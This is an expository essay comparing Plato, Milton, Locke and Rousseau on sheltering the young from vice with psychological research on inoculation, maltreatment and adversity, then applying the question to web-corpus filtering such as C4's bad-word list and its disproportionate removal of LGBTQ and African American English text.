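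Locke writes that "the only fence against the world, is, a thorough knowledge of it," so he wants the tutor to describe the world to the pupil before he enters it. The tutor should gradually explain which vices are in fashion and how people will try to draw the young man into them, and point out others whom such people have ruined. He should also warn him that companions who lead him into disgrace will later join in despising him, and that people who tell him not to let his tutor govern him want to govern him themselves.

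Locke considers the objection that describing vices to a young man teaches them to him. He admits there is "a good deal" in this and that everything depends on how the tutor does it. But he thinks parents can no longer keep a son totally ignorant of vice unless they lock him in a closet for life, and the longer they keep him blindfolded, the less he will see when he comes out. He compares a young man sheltered this way to an owl in daylight, with all the birds of the town chirping around it and a few birds of prey among them.

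Locke says such cases are extremely common but describes none in detail. The young men he has in mind had been both ignorant and harshly disciplined, so harshness alone might explain their rebellion. To separate the two causes, he would have needed to compare well-informed boys from severe homes with ignorant boys from gentle ones. Psychologists have since tested whether warning people in advance helps them resist persuasion, but Locke had only his impressions. His plan also depends on an exceptional tutor, and he concedes that such people are rare and won't work for ordinary wages.

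On small children, Locke was much closer to Plato. He thought a father should not forbid a vice until the child had shown signs of it, because the child would learn from the prohibition that people do such things. He considered the example of servants the most dangerous of all, and wanted the tutor to keep the boy away from them without forbidding their company, since forbidding it would only "give him an itch after it".

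### Rousseau on negative education

In *Emile, or Education* (1762), Rousseau brings up an imaginary boy in the country, far from footmen and fashionable people. He believed that every vice enters a child from outside, and that a careful observer can trace how it got in. He also believed that reason develops late, so vices can take root between birth and the age of twelve, while the child has no means of fighting them. By the time he has the means, they are too deeply rooted to remove.

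Rousseau concludes that early education should be "merely negative". The tutor protects the boy's heart from vice and his mind from error instead of teaching him virtue or truth. Otherwise, he tries to lose time rather than save it. Rousseau claims that if the tutor could bring a healthy boy to the age of twelve unable to tell his right hand from his left, the boy would then learn so fast that he would end as a prodigy.

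Plato wanted to replace bad stories with good ones, but Rousseau distrusted even the good ones. He says that children misunderstand the ideas in moral lectures and then use them against the lecturer, and that adults who make a child promise things teach him to lie.

The boy will still see some bad behaviour, and Rousseau plans for it. When Emile sees a man in a rage, the tutor says nothing until the boy asks, and then tells him that the poor man is ill and has a fever. The tutor lets Emile see the anger but labels it an illness, which Rousseau expects to work better than a sermon. The label isn't very accurate, though. Rousseau imagines little Emile walking up to the angrier of two quarrelling neighbours and telling him, with pity, that he is ill. The tutor takes the boy away before he can see what happens. Emile has learned to dislike anger, but not why the neighbours were quarrelling or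 which of them was in the wrong.

Rousseau asks whether this education would require keeping the boy on the moon or a desert island. He grants that the difficulties may be impossible to overcome, but answers that whoever comes nearest to the ideal will do best. This assumes that partial sheltering brings a proportionate share of the benefit. If Locke is right, it might not, since a boy who is almost perfectly ignorant could be worse off when he first meets vice than one who had met it regularly. Rousseau partly admits this when he says that children brought up in society need instruction earlier than those brought up in seclusion.

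Rousseau also assumes that reason arrives at a certain age. If judgement grows with practice, as most skills do, a boy who has had little to judge before twelve will not be good at it by then. And the only evidence that the method works is Emile, a fictional pupil whose progress Rousseau decided.

### Description and experience

People know a vice by description when they have heard or read what it is like, and by experience when they have met it in someone else or, in a stronger sense, practised it themselves. None of these writers thought that the young should learn about vice by practising it. Plato's old judge has spent years watching unjust people, so when Plato says that the judge knows injustice by "mere knowledge and not by experience of his own", he means that the judge has never been unjust himself, not that he learned about injustice from books.

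Milton thought reading could supply what a mature person needs. Locke insisted that a tutor learns about the world by living in it and observing it, not from much reading, although the pupil learns most of this from the tutor's descriptions. Locke would also let the pupil have an occasional small misadventure, as long as it didn't harm his innocence, health or reputation.

Rousseau trusted verbal teaching least of the four. To teach Emile about property, the tutor helps him plant beans, and the boy waters them every day until he finds that the gardener has torn them up. Emile is furious, but the gardener explains that the boy had planted them on top of his Maltese melons and ruined the seed. Emile has felt an injustice and learned that he committed one first.

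A description of vice is a more useful warning if it includes what makes the vice tempting. Suppose a charming stranger at an inn invites a young man to play cards for small stakes. If the young man's tutor has told him only that cheats exist, he will watch for someone who looks like a villain, and the stranger doesn't. If the tutor has explained that cheats usually let their victim win at first, he may become suspicious after winning three hands in a row. If he has already lost a shilling this way, he probably won't sit down. This is why Milton wanted readers to see vice with "all her baits and seeming pleasures", which an expurgated book tends to leave out.

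Even a good description of one kind of fraud may not prepare a young man for another. Someone who has been warned about cheating at cards could still buy a lame horse from the same cheat. Locke seems to have expected his pupil to learn from particular warnings how to judge people in general, but he doesn't say how many warnings that would take.

### Early or late, a little or a lot

Plato and Milton disagree less than their reputations suggest, because Plato is mostly discussing children's stories and Milton is discussing books for adults. They still disagree about adults, since Plato would also forbid grown citizens to hear that the gods cause evil. But all four writers wanted to protect small children and thought that at least some adults should understand vice. They cared at least as much about when people first encountered vice as about how often they encountered it.

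Plato and Rousseau had different reasons for delaying a child's exposure to vice, and whether delay is enough depends on the reason. If early opinions are permanent, as Plato thought, a story that harms a child of six may not harm a man of thirty, and delay works by itself. If the danger is that children can't yet judge, as Rousseau thought, delay helps only when their judgement improves in the meantime. In the fourth book of Emile, Rousseau uses history to show his pupil the vices of mankind, so that the boy can watch people behave badly without being able to join in. Locke preferred to begin sooner and go slowly, "the earlier the better", provided that the guide was skilful. He was afraid that a young man sheltered for eighteen years would then meet every vice within a week.

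A developer who filters abuse out of pretraining and then teaches the model about it in post-training follows roughly the order Plato recommended. None of these writers supports filtering it out and never returning to the subject. Rathi and Radford's point that pretraining is hard to undo resembles Plato's belief that first impressions are permanent, and developers can test the idea far more easily than he could.

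### Good conduct or merit

Milton wanted people to deserve praise, and someone who has never been tempted to steal deserves little for being honest. But a shopkeeper hiring a cashier doesn't care whether honesty is praiseworthy, and would probably prefer an applicant who has never thought of stealing to one who thinks of it daily and resists. When only good conduct is wanted, the argument from merit gives no reason to allow temptation. This applies to language models, since nobody needs a model to deserve praise for leaving out a slur.

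Milton's comparison with the miser may not apply to models either. The miser was greedy before he had any treasure, so taking it away leaves him greedy, and Milton held that all of us bring impurity into the world. A model begins pretraining with no tendency to produce insults. If it picks up that tendency from its training text, removing the text removes a cause of the tendency, not merely an opportunity to act on it.

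Milton's claim that virtue requires knowledge of vice is harder to dismiss than his claim that it must be tested by temptation. A shopkeeper needs a cashier who can spot a forged banknote, whether or not she has ever struggled with temptation.

Plato, like Milton, saw that good conduct can also depend on surroundings. DiRado, in *Cephalus, the Myth of Er, and Remaining Virtuous in Unvirtuous Times*, argues that Plato considered virtue without philosophy highly unstable, because it rests on the customs of a particular city and has no foundation once those customs are gone. The *Republic* ends with a myth in which dead souls choose their next lives. The first to choose had lived in a well-ordered city and been good out of habit. He quickly chooses the greatest tyranny, and only afterwards learns that he will eat his own children. Most of the souls who had suffered and had watched others suffer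 take longer to choose.

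## What psychology has found about sheltered beliefs and sheltered children

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested a narrower version of Locke's idea that sheltered young people soon give up their principles when challenged. They attacked beliefs that students had probably never heard anyone question and measured how far the students' confidence fell. Other psychologists have since studied children who grew up with too much anger, parents who restrict what their children watch, and adults who have had almost no misfortune. The experiments on beliefs support the firmest conclusions because the experimenters chose what each participant read, but they concern only what people believe after reading an essay.

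### Beliefs that nobody had attacked

McGuire assumed that people avoid arguments against their own beliefs. He thought this left them confident but easy to persuade, since they had never practised defending those beliefs and saw no reason to. He compared them to a person raised without germs, who seems healthy until the first infection. A dose of weakened virus would protect that person, and McGuire expected weakened objections to protect a belief in the same way. Psychologists call this method inoculation, and researchers now also use the name for some ways of training language models.

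The students' sheltered beliefs were truisms about health: people should brush their teeth after every meal, mental illness is not contagious, penicillin has almost always been a great benefit, and everyone should have a chest X-ray every year. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments, reports that more than three-quarters of the students tested marked the very top of a 15-point scale. On this scale, 13 to 15 means "definitely true", 10 to 12 "probably true", 7 to 9 "uncertain" and 4 to 6 "probably false".

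The students came to two sessions, two days apart, and thought they were taking a test of analytical skill. In the first session they worked on arguments supporting a truism, or on objections to it with refutations. In the second they read a strong attack on the truism and then rated their belief in it.

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, a follow-up with 168 University of Illinois students, McGuire (1961) tested whether the protection extended to objections the students hadn't met. One message defended the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year by refuting the objections that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The attack then used either those two objections or two new ones, that check-ups cause hypochondria and that people with symptoms would wait for their next appointment.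 This time the students read everything in one sitting.

| What students read before rating their belief | Mean belief, first experiment | Mean belief, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the truism | 12.62 | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 6.64 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 7.39 | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then attack using the same ones | just over 10 | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then attack using new ones | – | 9.96 |
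| Supporting arguments and refuted objections (either order), then attack using new ones | – | 11.25 |

In the first experiment, a single attack lowered the average student's rating of a belief by six points, from almost "definitely true" to roughly "uncertain". Supporting arguments prevented less than one point of that drop, while refuted objections prevented more than half of it.

In the follow-up, the order was reversed before any attack. Students who had read only supporting arguments rated their belief at 13.48, and those who had read only refuted objections rated it at 11.30. A teacher who judged lessons by how strongly the class agreed at the end would therefore choose the lesson that prepared pupils worse for the objections it left out.

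The protection could also be very narrow. In the follow-up, students who had read only refutations did no better against new objections than students with no preparation. But Vinson describes another of McGuire's experiments, in which the attack came a week after the preparation. The attack alone reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73, whereas students who had first seen different objections refuted ended at 8.70. McGuire's explanation was that people look for arguments in favour of a belief once they discover it is open to attack, and that this takes time. The direct evidence for this was weak, since prepared students produced only slightly more arguments of their own, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

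Students in the same experiment also rated how credible they found the attack. Those without preparation gave it an average of about 54 out of 70, and those who had seen the same objections refuted gave it about 45. Students who had seen different objections refuted gave a similarly low rating. They may have learned to distrust any attack on the truism, which would make them resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

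That possibility matters because the truisms weren't all true, and inoculation helps people keep false beliefs as well as true ones. Doctors have since stopped recommending yearly chest X-rays for everyone, so a student who gave up that belief in 1961 was moving toward the correct view.

McGuire showed that truisms held up better against a later attack when students had first read objections together with their refutations than when they had read only arguments for their own side. The attack also exposed students to objections, but without refutations, and it weakened the truisms. McGuire didn't show that sheltering had made the truisms fragile. To test that, he would have needed to attack beliefs that students were used to defending equally strongly, and to allow for beliefs near the top of the scale having further to fall.

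Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first experiment with 679 students from Dutch universities. They used one of the old truisms, reworded to cover antibiotics, and a new one about the importance of investing in education. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no preparation, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and by 1.40 among those who had read refuted objections.

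McGuire's main result held up, but beliefs fell much less than in the original study. Even the unprepared students averaged 10.91 after the attack, which is still "probably true", and the inoculated students finished only 0.6 of a point higher. On the antibiotics belief alone, inoculated students didn't resist the attack significantly better than unprepared ones.

The researchers also had trouble finding sheltered beliefs to test. In a pilot with 56 students, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average rating of 13. In the main study, the researchers excluded 188 volunteers who rated at least one of the two beliefs below 10. Fransen and colleagues suggest that students today have heard more competing opinions.

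### Better judgement or more suspicion

Most recent research on inoculation concerns misinformation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes two versions. One warns people about a particular false claim and refutes it in advance. The other teaches them techniques common in misleading stories, such as emotional manipulation and bad logic. Fransen and colleagues point out that the second version departs from McGuire's method because it trains people to recognise manipulation instead of strengthening a belief they already hold.

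A test of how well people recognize false headlines must also count the true headlines they reject. Suppose a woman reads ten false headlines and ten true ones, and rejects six of the false ones and two of the true ones. After training, she rejects eight of the false ones. She has become better at telling them apart if she still rejects only two true ones, but if she now rejects four, she may only have become more suspicious.

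Signal detection theory, a method for separating these two changes, measures discrimination as

d′ = z(share of false headlines rejected) − z(share of true headlines rejected),

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Before training, her score is z(0.6) − z(0.2), or 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. If she rejects eight false headlines and two true ones afterwards, it rises to 1.68. If she rejects eight and four, it is 0.84 + 0.25, which is 1.09 again. She catches more false headlines in the second case but hasn't become any better at recognising them. Plato's clever rogue, who suspects everyone, would catch all ten.

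Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling true information from false or more suspicious of both. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people believed misinformation less, by 0.36 of a standard deviation, and real information slightly more, by 0.20, whereas general suspicion would have lowered belief in both. But Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised what they called serious concerns about that work in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, so its figures are a weak basis for any conclusion.

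Two later analyses used signal detection theory and reached nearly opposite results. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people better at telling true information from false without making them more suspicious. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, covered 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their ability to tell the difference.

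The choice of headlines might explain some of the disagreement. If the headlines in the second test are easier, people will seem to have learned something. *Re-examining the bad news game*, which tested the online inoculation game Bad News in India, guarded against this by swapping the two sets of headlines for some players. It found no overall change in discrimination or suspicion, but it did find a shift towards suspicion among players who saw the headlines in the order an earlier study had used.

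Inoculation may also change what people choose to read. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) report in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* that it steered people away from dubious news but failed to neutralise the misinformation itself. That is still useful for anyone who can avoid bad sources. However, the protection seems to be modest and to fade fairly quickly without reinforcement, according to *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a Faunalytics research summary for animal advocates.

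### Children who saw too much anger

Physically abused children have seen far more anger than most children. Seth Pollak and Pawan Sinha reported in 2002 that these children could identify an angry face from less visual information than other children. That year, Pollak and Doris Kistler also reported that abused children put the boundary between anger and other emotions in a different place, so they called some ambiguous faces angry when other children did not.

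Both results could reflect sharper recognition, a readiness to say "angry", or both. A child who guesses anger early will identify angry faces sooner but will also mislabel more of the other faces. A face blended from anger and fear may have no correct label, so a shifted boundary doesn't by itself show that either group recognizes emotions better.

A shifted boundary can still be sensible. Suppose a child thinks there is a probability p that his father is angry. If missing real anger does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, he should act as though his father is angry when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p is above F/(F + M). If the two harms are equal, that threshold is 0.5. If missing the anger means a beating, and that is nine times as bad as keeping out of the way for no reason, the threshold falls to 0.1. The same threshold works badly at school, where the child will treat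 many tired or worried teachers as angry.

The most direct evidence of bias comes from street children. In *Impact of Childhood Maltreatment on the Recognition of Facial Expressions of Emotions*, street children and other children of the same age chose an emotion label for each face. Both groups overused "anger", the street children more than the others. The street children mistook both fear and sadness for anger, while the other children mistook only sadness for it. A child who mistakes a classmate's fear for anger may respond with hostility instead of help.

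*Evidence for Anger Saliency during the Recognition of Chimeric Facial Expressions*, a study of young Ebola survivors, complicates this explanation. The researchers combined halves of two different expressions into one face. If survivors just preferred the answer "anger", they should have overused it whatever the face showed. With one exception among the combinations, they favoured anger more than the comparison children did only when half of the face was angry. The researchers concluded that angry features stood out more to the survivors. That is a change in perception, not just in how they answer, but noticing the angry half of a face more doesn't mean judging the whole face better.

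Systematic reviews haven't settled whether maltreated children recognize emotions better than other children. *Facial emotion processing and recognition among maltreated children* found that in most of the seven studies it covered, abused children identified emotions correctly more often overall. Other researchers found no advantage. In *Maltreatment and Emotion Recognition Among Brazilian Adolescents*, maltreated teenagers correctly identified an average of 3.9 out of 8 angry faces, against 4.6 in the comparison group. Both groups mistook an average of fewer than one of 32 other faces for angry. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

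The experience of abuse may also make children less accurate at reading some emotions, much as Plato's rogue had difficulty with honest people. *The Relationship between Child Maltreatment and Emotion Recognition* reports that abused children recognised negative emotions as well as other children did but were worse at recognising positive ones, perhaps because they had seen fewer of them at home.

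A lack of experience can have a similar effect. *Effects of Early Neglect Experience on Recognition and Processing of Facial Expressions* describes a study in which people who had lived in institutional care were worse at identifying happy faces, but not frightened, sad or angry ones. The reviewers suggest that they had seen fewer happy faces as children. Pollak's earlier work, summarised in *Recognition of children's emotional facial expressions among mothers*, found that neglected children had more trouble telling expressions apart than either abused or other children.

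This finding is some of the best support for the worry about naivety, because it links not having experienced something to not recognizing it. But neglect deprives a child of much more than facial expressions, including conversation, food and medical care, and lacking any of these could affect the child's test results.

### Banning and discussing

Parents who want to protect children from violent or sexual media can ban the material, which researchers call restrictive mediation, or talk about it, which they call active mediation. In co-viewing, the parent just watches with the child. *Smartphone Ownership, Minors' Well-being, and Parental Mediation Strategies* divides restriction into rules about access, such as an hour of television a day, and rules about content. Only rules about content count as sheltering here, since a child can see a lot of violence in an hour.

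There is no clear evidence that discussion prepares children better than bans, although it should if McGuire's results carry over to families. *Measuring Parental Behavior towards Children's Use of Media and Screen-Devices* describes the effects of parents' strategies on children's media time and problematic use as inconsistent. It also describes a 2016 meta-analysis by Collier and colleagues of how restriction, discussion and co-viewing relate to viewing time, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. These outcomes mostly concern conduct, so a child could do well on all of them and still fail to recognise a manipulative advertisement or a dangerous stranger online.

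Questionnaires also don't separate the strategies well. *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?* cites a review of ten questionnaires that found no consistent evidence that they measure distinct approaches. In the data for *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries*, restriction correlated at 0.40 with a broader form of active mediation that encourages safe use, and both correlated at about 0.5 with monitoring. Parents who ban more also tend to discuss more, so comparing families that ban with families that discuss leaves out many households that do both.

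Strict parents also differ from other parents to begin with. *How and Why Parents Guide the Media Use of Young Children* found that parents who worried about the harmful effects of media restricted their children's media use more. Some of those parents may be worried because their child is already in trouble.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that bans have no effect, and that 40 of 200 children are already aggressive. Parents ban violent programmes for 30 of those 40 children and for 50 of the other 160. Among the 80 children with a ban, 30 are aggressive, or 38%. Among the 120 without one, 10 are, or 8%. A researcher who surveyed these families once would find aggression more than four times as common among the children with a ban.

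The error can also make restriction look more effective than it is. Careful parents may both restrict television and know where their children are at night, so a study may attribute the effects of supervision to the restriction. Following families over several years helps because researchers can see whether the ban or the aggression came first, but parents may also react to early signs that a questionnaire doesn't pick up. A better test would be to teach one randomly chosen group of parents to discuss programmes and another to ban them, then measure how the children behave and what they can recognise.

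### How much adversity

The psychologist Richard Dienstbier argued that limited stress, with time to recover, toughens people against later hardship, while constant stress or complete shelter leaves them less able to cope. Seery, Holman and Silver (2010) tested this in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, using 2,398 American adults from a panel that closely resembled the national population.

Participants went through a list of 37 kinds of bad event, including serious illness, assault, a parent's death, divorce, financial trouble and natural disasters, and gave their age each time one happened to them. The researchers counted up to four instances of each kind. They then measured distress, difficulty with daily life, life satisfaction and symptoms of post-traumatic stress in up to four surveys between 2002 and 2004. In one survey, they also asked about bad events in the previous six months.

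People with some past adversity did better on all four measures than people with either none or a great deal of it. They were also the least affected by recent bad events.

The researchers looked for a curve of the form

outcome = a + bx + cx²,

where x is the number of past events. If distress were 10 − 2x + 0.25x², for example, it would be 10 for someone with no past events, 6 for someone with four and 22 for someone with twelve. The turning point is at −b/2c, here four events. Finding a curve isn't enough, because the turning point could lie below zero, in which case every additional event would make things worse. Seery and colleagues therefore stress that the reversal has to occur within the range of events that people in the sample actually report.

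The left end of the curve depends on people who report no adversity. They are unusual, since most people suffer some serious misfortune, and they may differ in other ways. Some may have forgotten events or preferred not to mention them. Others may have few friends and relatives to lose, so they would report fewer bereavements and might also be less satisfied with their lives.

Experiments on animals avoid this problem. Seery and colleagues cite studies in which young monkeys exposed to occasional stress later coped better with new kinds of stress than unexposed monkeys did. These results make it plausible that some stress toughens people, but they don't show how much adversity would help a person, or whether a divorce has the same effect as brief stress in a laboratory.

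Later studies of people have given mixed results. Kok, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Steeling or Sensitizing?*, followed 2,069 Dutch adults, aged 55 to 84 at the start, for up to 16 years. People with more past misfortunes had more symptoms of depression, but each new misfortune affected them less. This supports the idea that experience toughens people, but the study did not find that a moderate amount protects best.

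Part of that toughening may come from how the data were analysed. Kok and colleagues used the logarithm of the symptom score, which makes the same rise look smaller in someone who already has many symptoms. A rise from 5 to 8 multiplies the score by 1.6, while a rise from 15 to 18 multiplies it by only 1.2. If a death in the family added three points to everyone's score, people with a harder past and more symptoms would still seem less affected.

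Other studies found no sign of the curve. In *Introducing two types of psychological resilience*, anxiety and depression rose with the number of stressful events (a correlation of 0.33), and life satisfaction fell (−0.31). A curve fit the data essentially no better than a straight line. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* predicted that moderate adversity would be best and didn't find that either, though it calls for larger and more representative samples before a firm conclusion.

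There is much stronger evidence that a lot of adversity is harmful than that having none is. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* links accumulated misfortune to more depression, lower life satisfaction and poorer quality of life. A parent who used the curve to justify arranging hardships for a child would be relying on the part of it with the least evidence.

Adversity is also different from exposure to bad behaviour, and a person can experience either without the other. Someone who has lost a parent and survived a flood, for example, may never have heard a racist joke. The curve describes how people cope with misfortune, so it is relevant to whether a sheltered person would be resilient but hardly at all to whether that person could recognise vice.

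### Recognition, conduct and resilience

These studies give some support to the idea that people best recognise what they have often met. Children who have seen little happiness may miss it in a face, and children who have seen a lot of anger notice it early. But heavy exposure to anger can also move the boundary between anger and fear, so that the child mistakes fear for anger. Sheltered and harsh upbringings would therefore lead to different mistakes.

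The strongest evidence on resilience favours exposing people to an objection together with its refutation. Students who read both held on to their beliefs better than students who had heard only their own side. The experimenters, rather than the students or their parents, decided who read what. The advantage is fairly small in the modern replication, and it may not extend to new kinds of objection.

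The evidence about how people behave is the weakest. McGuire measured opinions, the studies of abused children measured how they labelled faces, and surveys of parents can't separate the effect of a ban from the parents' reasons for it. So psychology offers some support for Locke's remedy of describing vice to the young before they meet it, but his claim that sheltered young men run wild is mostly untested.

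## A word list that removed whole web pages

Google researchers built C4, a large web corpus, in 2019 and filtered it with a public list of bad words. Thomas Bowdler cut single words, but C4's makers deleted every web page that contained even one word on the list. Researchers have compared the text that the filter removed with the text that it left, which is impossible for a sheltered child because nobody can list everything the child never heard.

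### A list made for search suggestions

The list came from Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* says the company used it to keep bad words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock admits the choice of words is subjective and says its staff ask themselves, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

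That question makes sense for a search box. Customers can still type a word that the box doesn't suggest, so a list that is too long does little harm. When the same list is used to filter a training corpus, the model is never trained on the removed text.

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used the list more to clean up their data than to enforce moral standards. They wanted ordinary English prose from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They grouped offensive language with source code and placeholder text as material unlikely to help a model translate or summarise. If a page carried a warning about Javascript, they removed only that line, but if it contained a listed word, they removed the whole page.

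*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. That version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as the ones it kept.

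This rule is more likely to remove long pages, however respectable they are. Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list and these words appear at random. A page of n words then survives with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which is 96% for a page of 400 words, 87% for 1,400 words and less than 0.01% for a novel of 100,000 words. Real swear words come in clusters, so an actual novel would be more likely to survive, but a single listed word would still have removed a web page containing the whole of *Othello*.

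Raffel and colleagues also built the vocabulary of their model, T5, from the filtered text, so it had no token for "sex". Dodge and colleagues point out that when the word came up later, T5 received it as "s" followed by "ex".

Shutterstock's list is now out of date, and according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that combines many such lists, nobody maintains it any more. The successor has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and under C4's rule every extra word could remove more pages.

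### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages at random and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Some of the others corresponded to hate speech, but others covered medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The list clearly removed a lot of text that hardly anyone would call obscene.

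The researchers also searched for 22 sets of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two things go together:

PMI = log [p(mentioned and removed) / (p(mentioned) × p(removed))].

The PMI is zero if the list removed pages mentioning a group at the average rate, which was 7.6% of all pages. If it removed 30% of them, the PMI would be log(0.30/0.076), or about 1.4. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, well above words for race and ethnicity.

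A high value doesn't prove that pages were removed by mistake, because a lot of pornography uses the word "lesbian". So Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages in this small sample were the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

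The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues estimated them using a program trained on 60 million tweets to associate wording with census data on race and ethnicity in the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely kind of English | Pages the list removed | Share of pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
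| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues later counted 447,032 pages in African American English without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. They also found that the program recognised the dialect poorly. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics read a sample of the pages and found features of the dialect in only 23% of those the program had rated at least 90% likely to be in African American English. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

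The 42% is therefore partly a removal rate for pages about rap music, and the rate for everyday African American English could be higher or lower. The list still seemed to change which grammar survived. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature of the dialect before filtering and became much rarer afterward. Word lists don't target missing verbs, so the list probably removed the informal pages where people write that way.

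The list also partly worked, in that the three readers judged pages inappropriate or stereotyped less often after filtering. But they still judged 29% of the remaining pages inappropriate for a model to write and 25% stereotyped. Many of these pages had got past the list with asterisks or altered spellings. The readers hardly agreed on either question, so both percentages are rough.

Replacing the word list with a newer filter doesn't necessarily help. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on another web corpus, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that a filter for captioned images that doesn't use a list of bad words also excluded captions mentioning LGBTQ people at higher rates.

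### The 2026 audit of four filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the Shutterstock list, a list of slurs and two classifiers on sentences from 102,727 English Common Crawl documents that mentioned someone's gender or region of origin. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

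Stranisci and colleagues calculated these figures from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't mean that the list would delete three-quarters of web text about transgender people. The rates for all sentences are far lower. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that the same list removed 2.3% of sentences naming Western men and 4.2% of those naming Western women.

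Starting from flagged sentences also makes it hard to compare groups. Suppose the list flags 20 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, so it treats them equally. If the other filters flag 20 more sentences about the first group but only 5 more about the second, the list will have flagged 20 of the 40 flagged sentences about the first group and 20 of the 25 about the second, or 50% and 80%. This could explain some of the gap between 48.5% and 76.8%.

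It is also unclear what the percentages are percentages of. If every sentence counted had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for cisgender people would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 77%. Dodge and colleagues avoided these problems by comparing removed pages with the whole corpus, so their older audit is better evidence that the list singles out particular groups.

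Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics student interns read 500 sentences and weigh the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The interns would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. For example, one classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, and an annotator objected that removing the sentence would lose health information.

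The 88.5% probably overstates how often the filters are wrong. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails, separate models that check text while a chatbot is in use, and these tend to be the doubtful cases. Suppose the annotators would keep 95% of sentences where the systems disagree and 60% where they agree. They would then keep 88% of a sample in which disagreements make up 80%. If disagreements make up only 30% of what the filters flag in practice, the figure falls to about 71%.

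The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but two people who both usually answer "keep" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators can't represent how people from different backgrounds judge harm, and they treat the exercise as a first pass. The results support the claim that filters flag many sentences a careful reader would keep, but they don't establish a precise error rate.

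### Dropping toxic sentences or rewriting them

None of these audits trained models on both the filtered and unfiltered text to see what removal achieves. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) made this comparison with small models. BabyLM is a research competition for training models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Its corpus includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Classifiers still labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful, and when the researchers checked 200 of the labelled sentences, the vast majority were labelled correctly.

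The researchers measured bias by combining two tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence. A model that gives the stereotyped version a higher probability 60 times out of 100 scores 60, and an unbiased one scores 50. The researchers also tested grammar and basic knowledge of the world, because models that do better on those tests usually show more bias. A filter could therefore seem to reduce bias just by making the model worse at English.

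To rule this out, they trained models on three altered versions of the corpus:

- When they dropped every toxic sentence, bias fell significantly and performance fell slightly.
- When they dropped the same number of harmless sentences, performance fell by about as much, but bias did not fall to match.
- When another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrote the toxic sentences in harmless language, performance rose slightly but bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers discarded only the 0.42% of sentences that Llama couldn't clean up.

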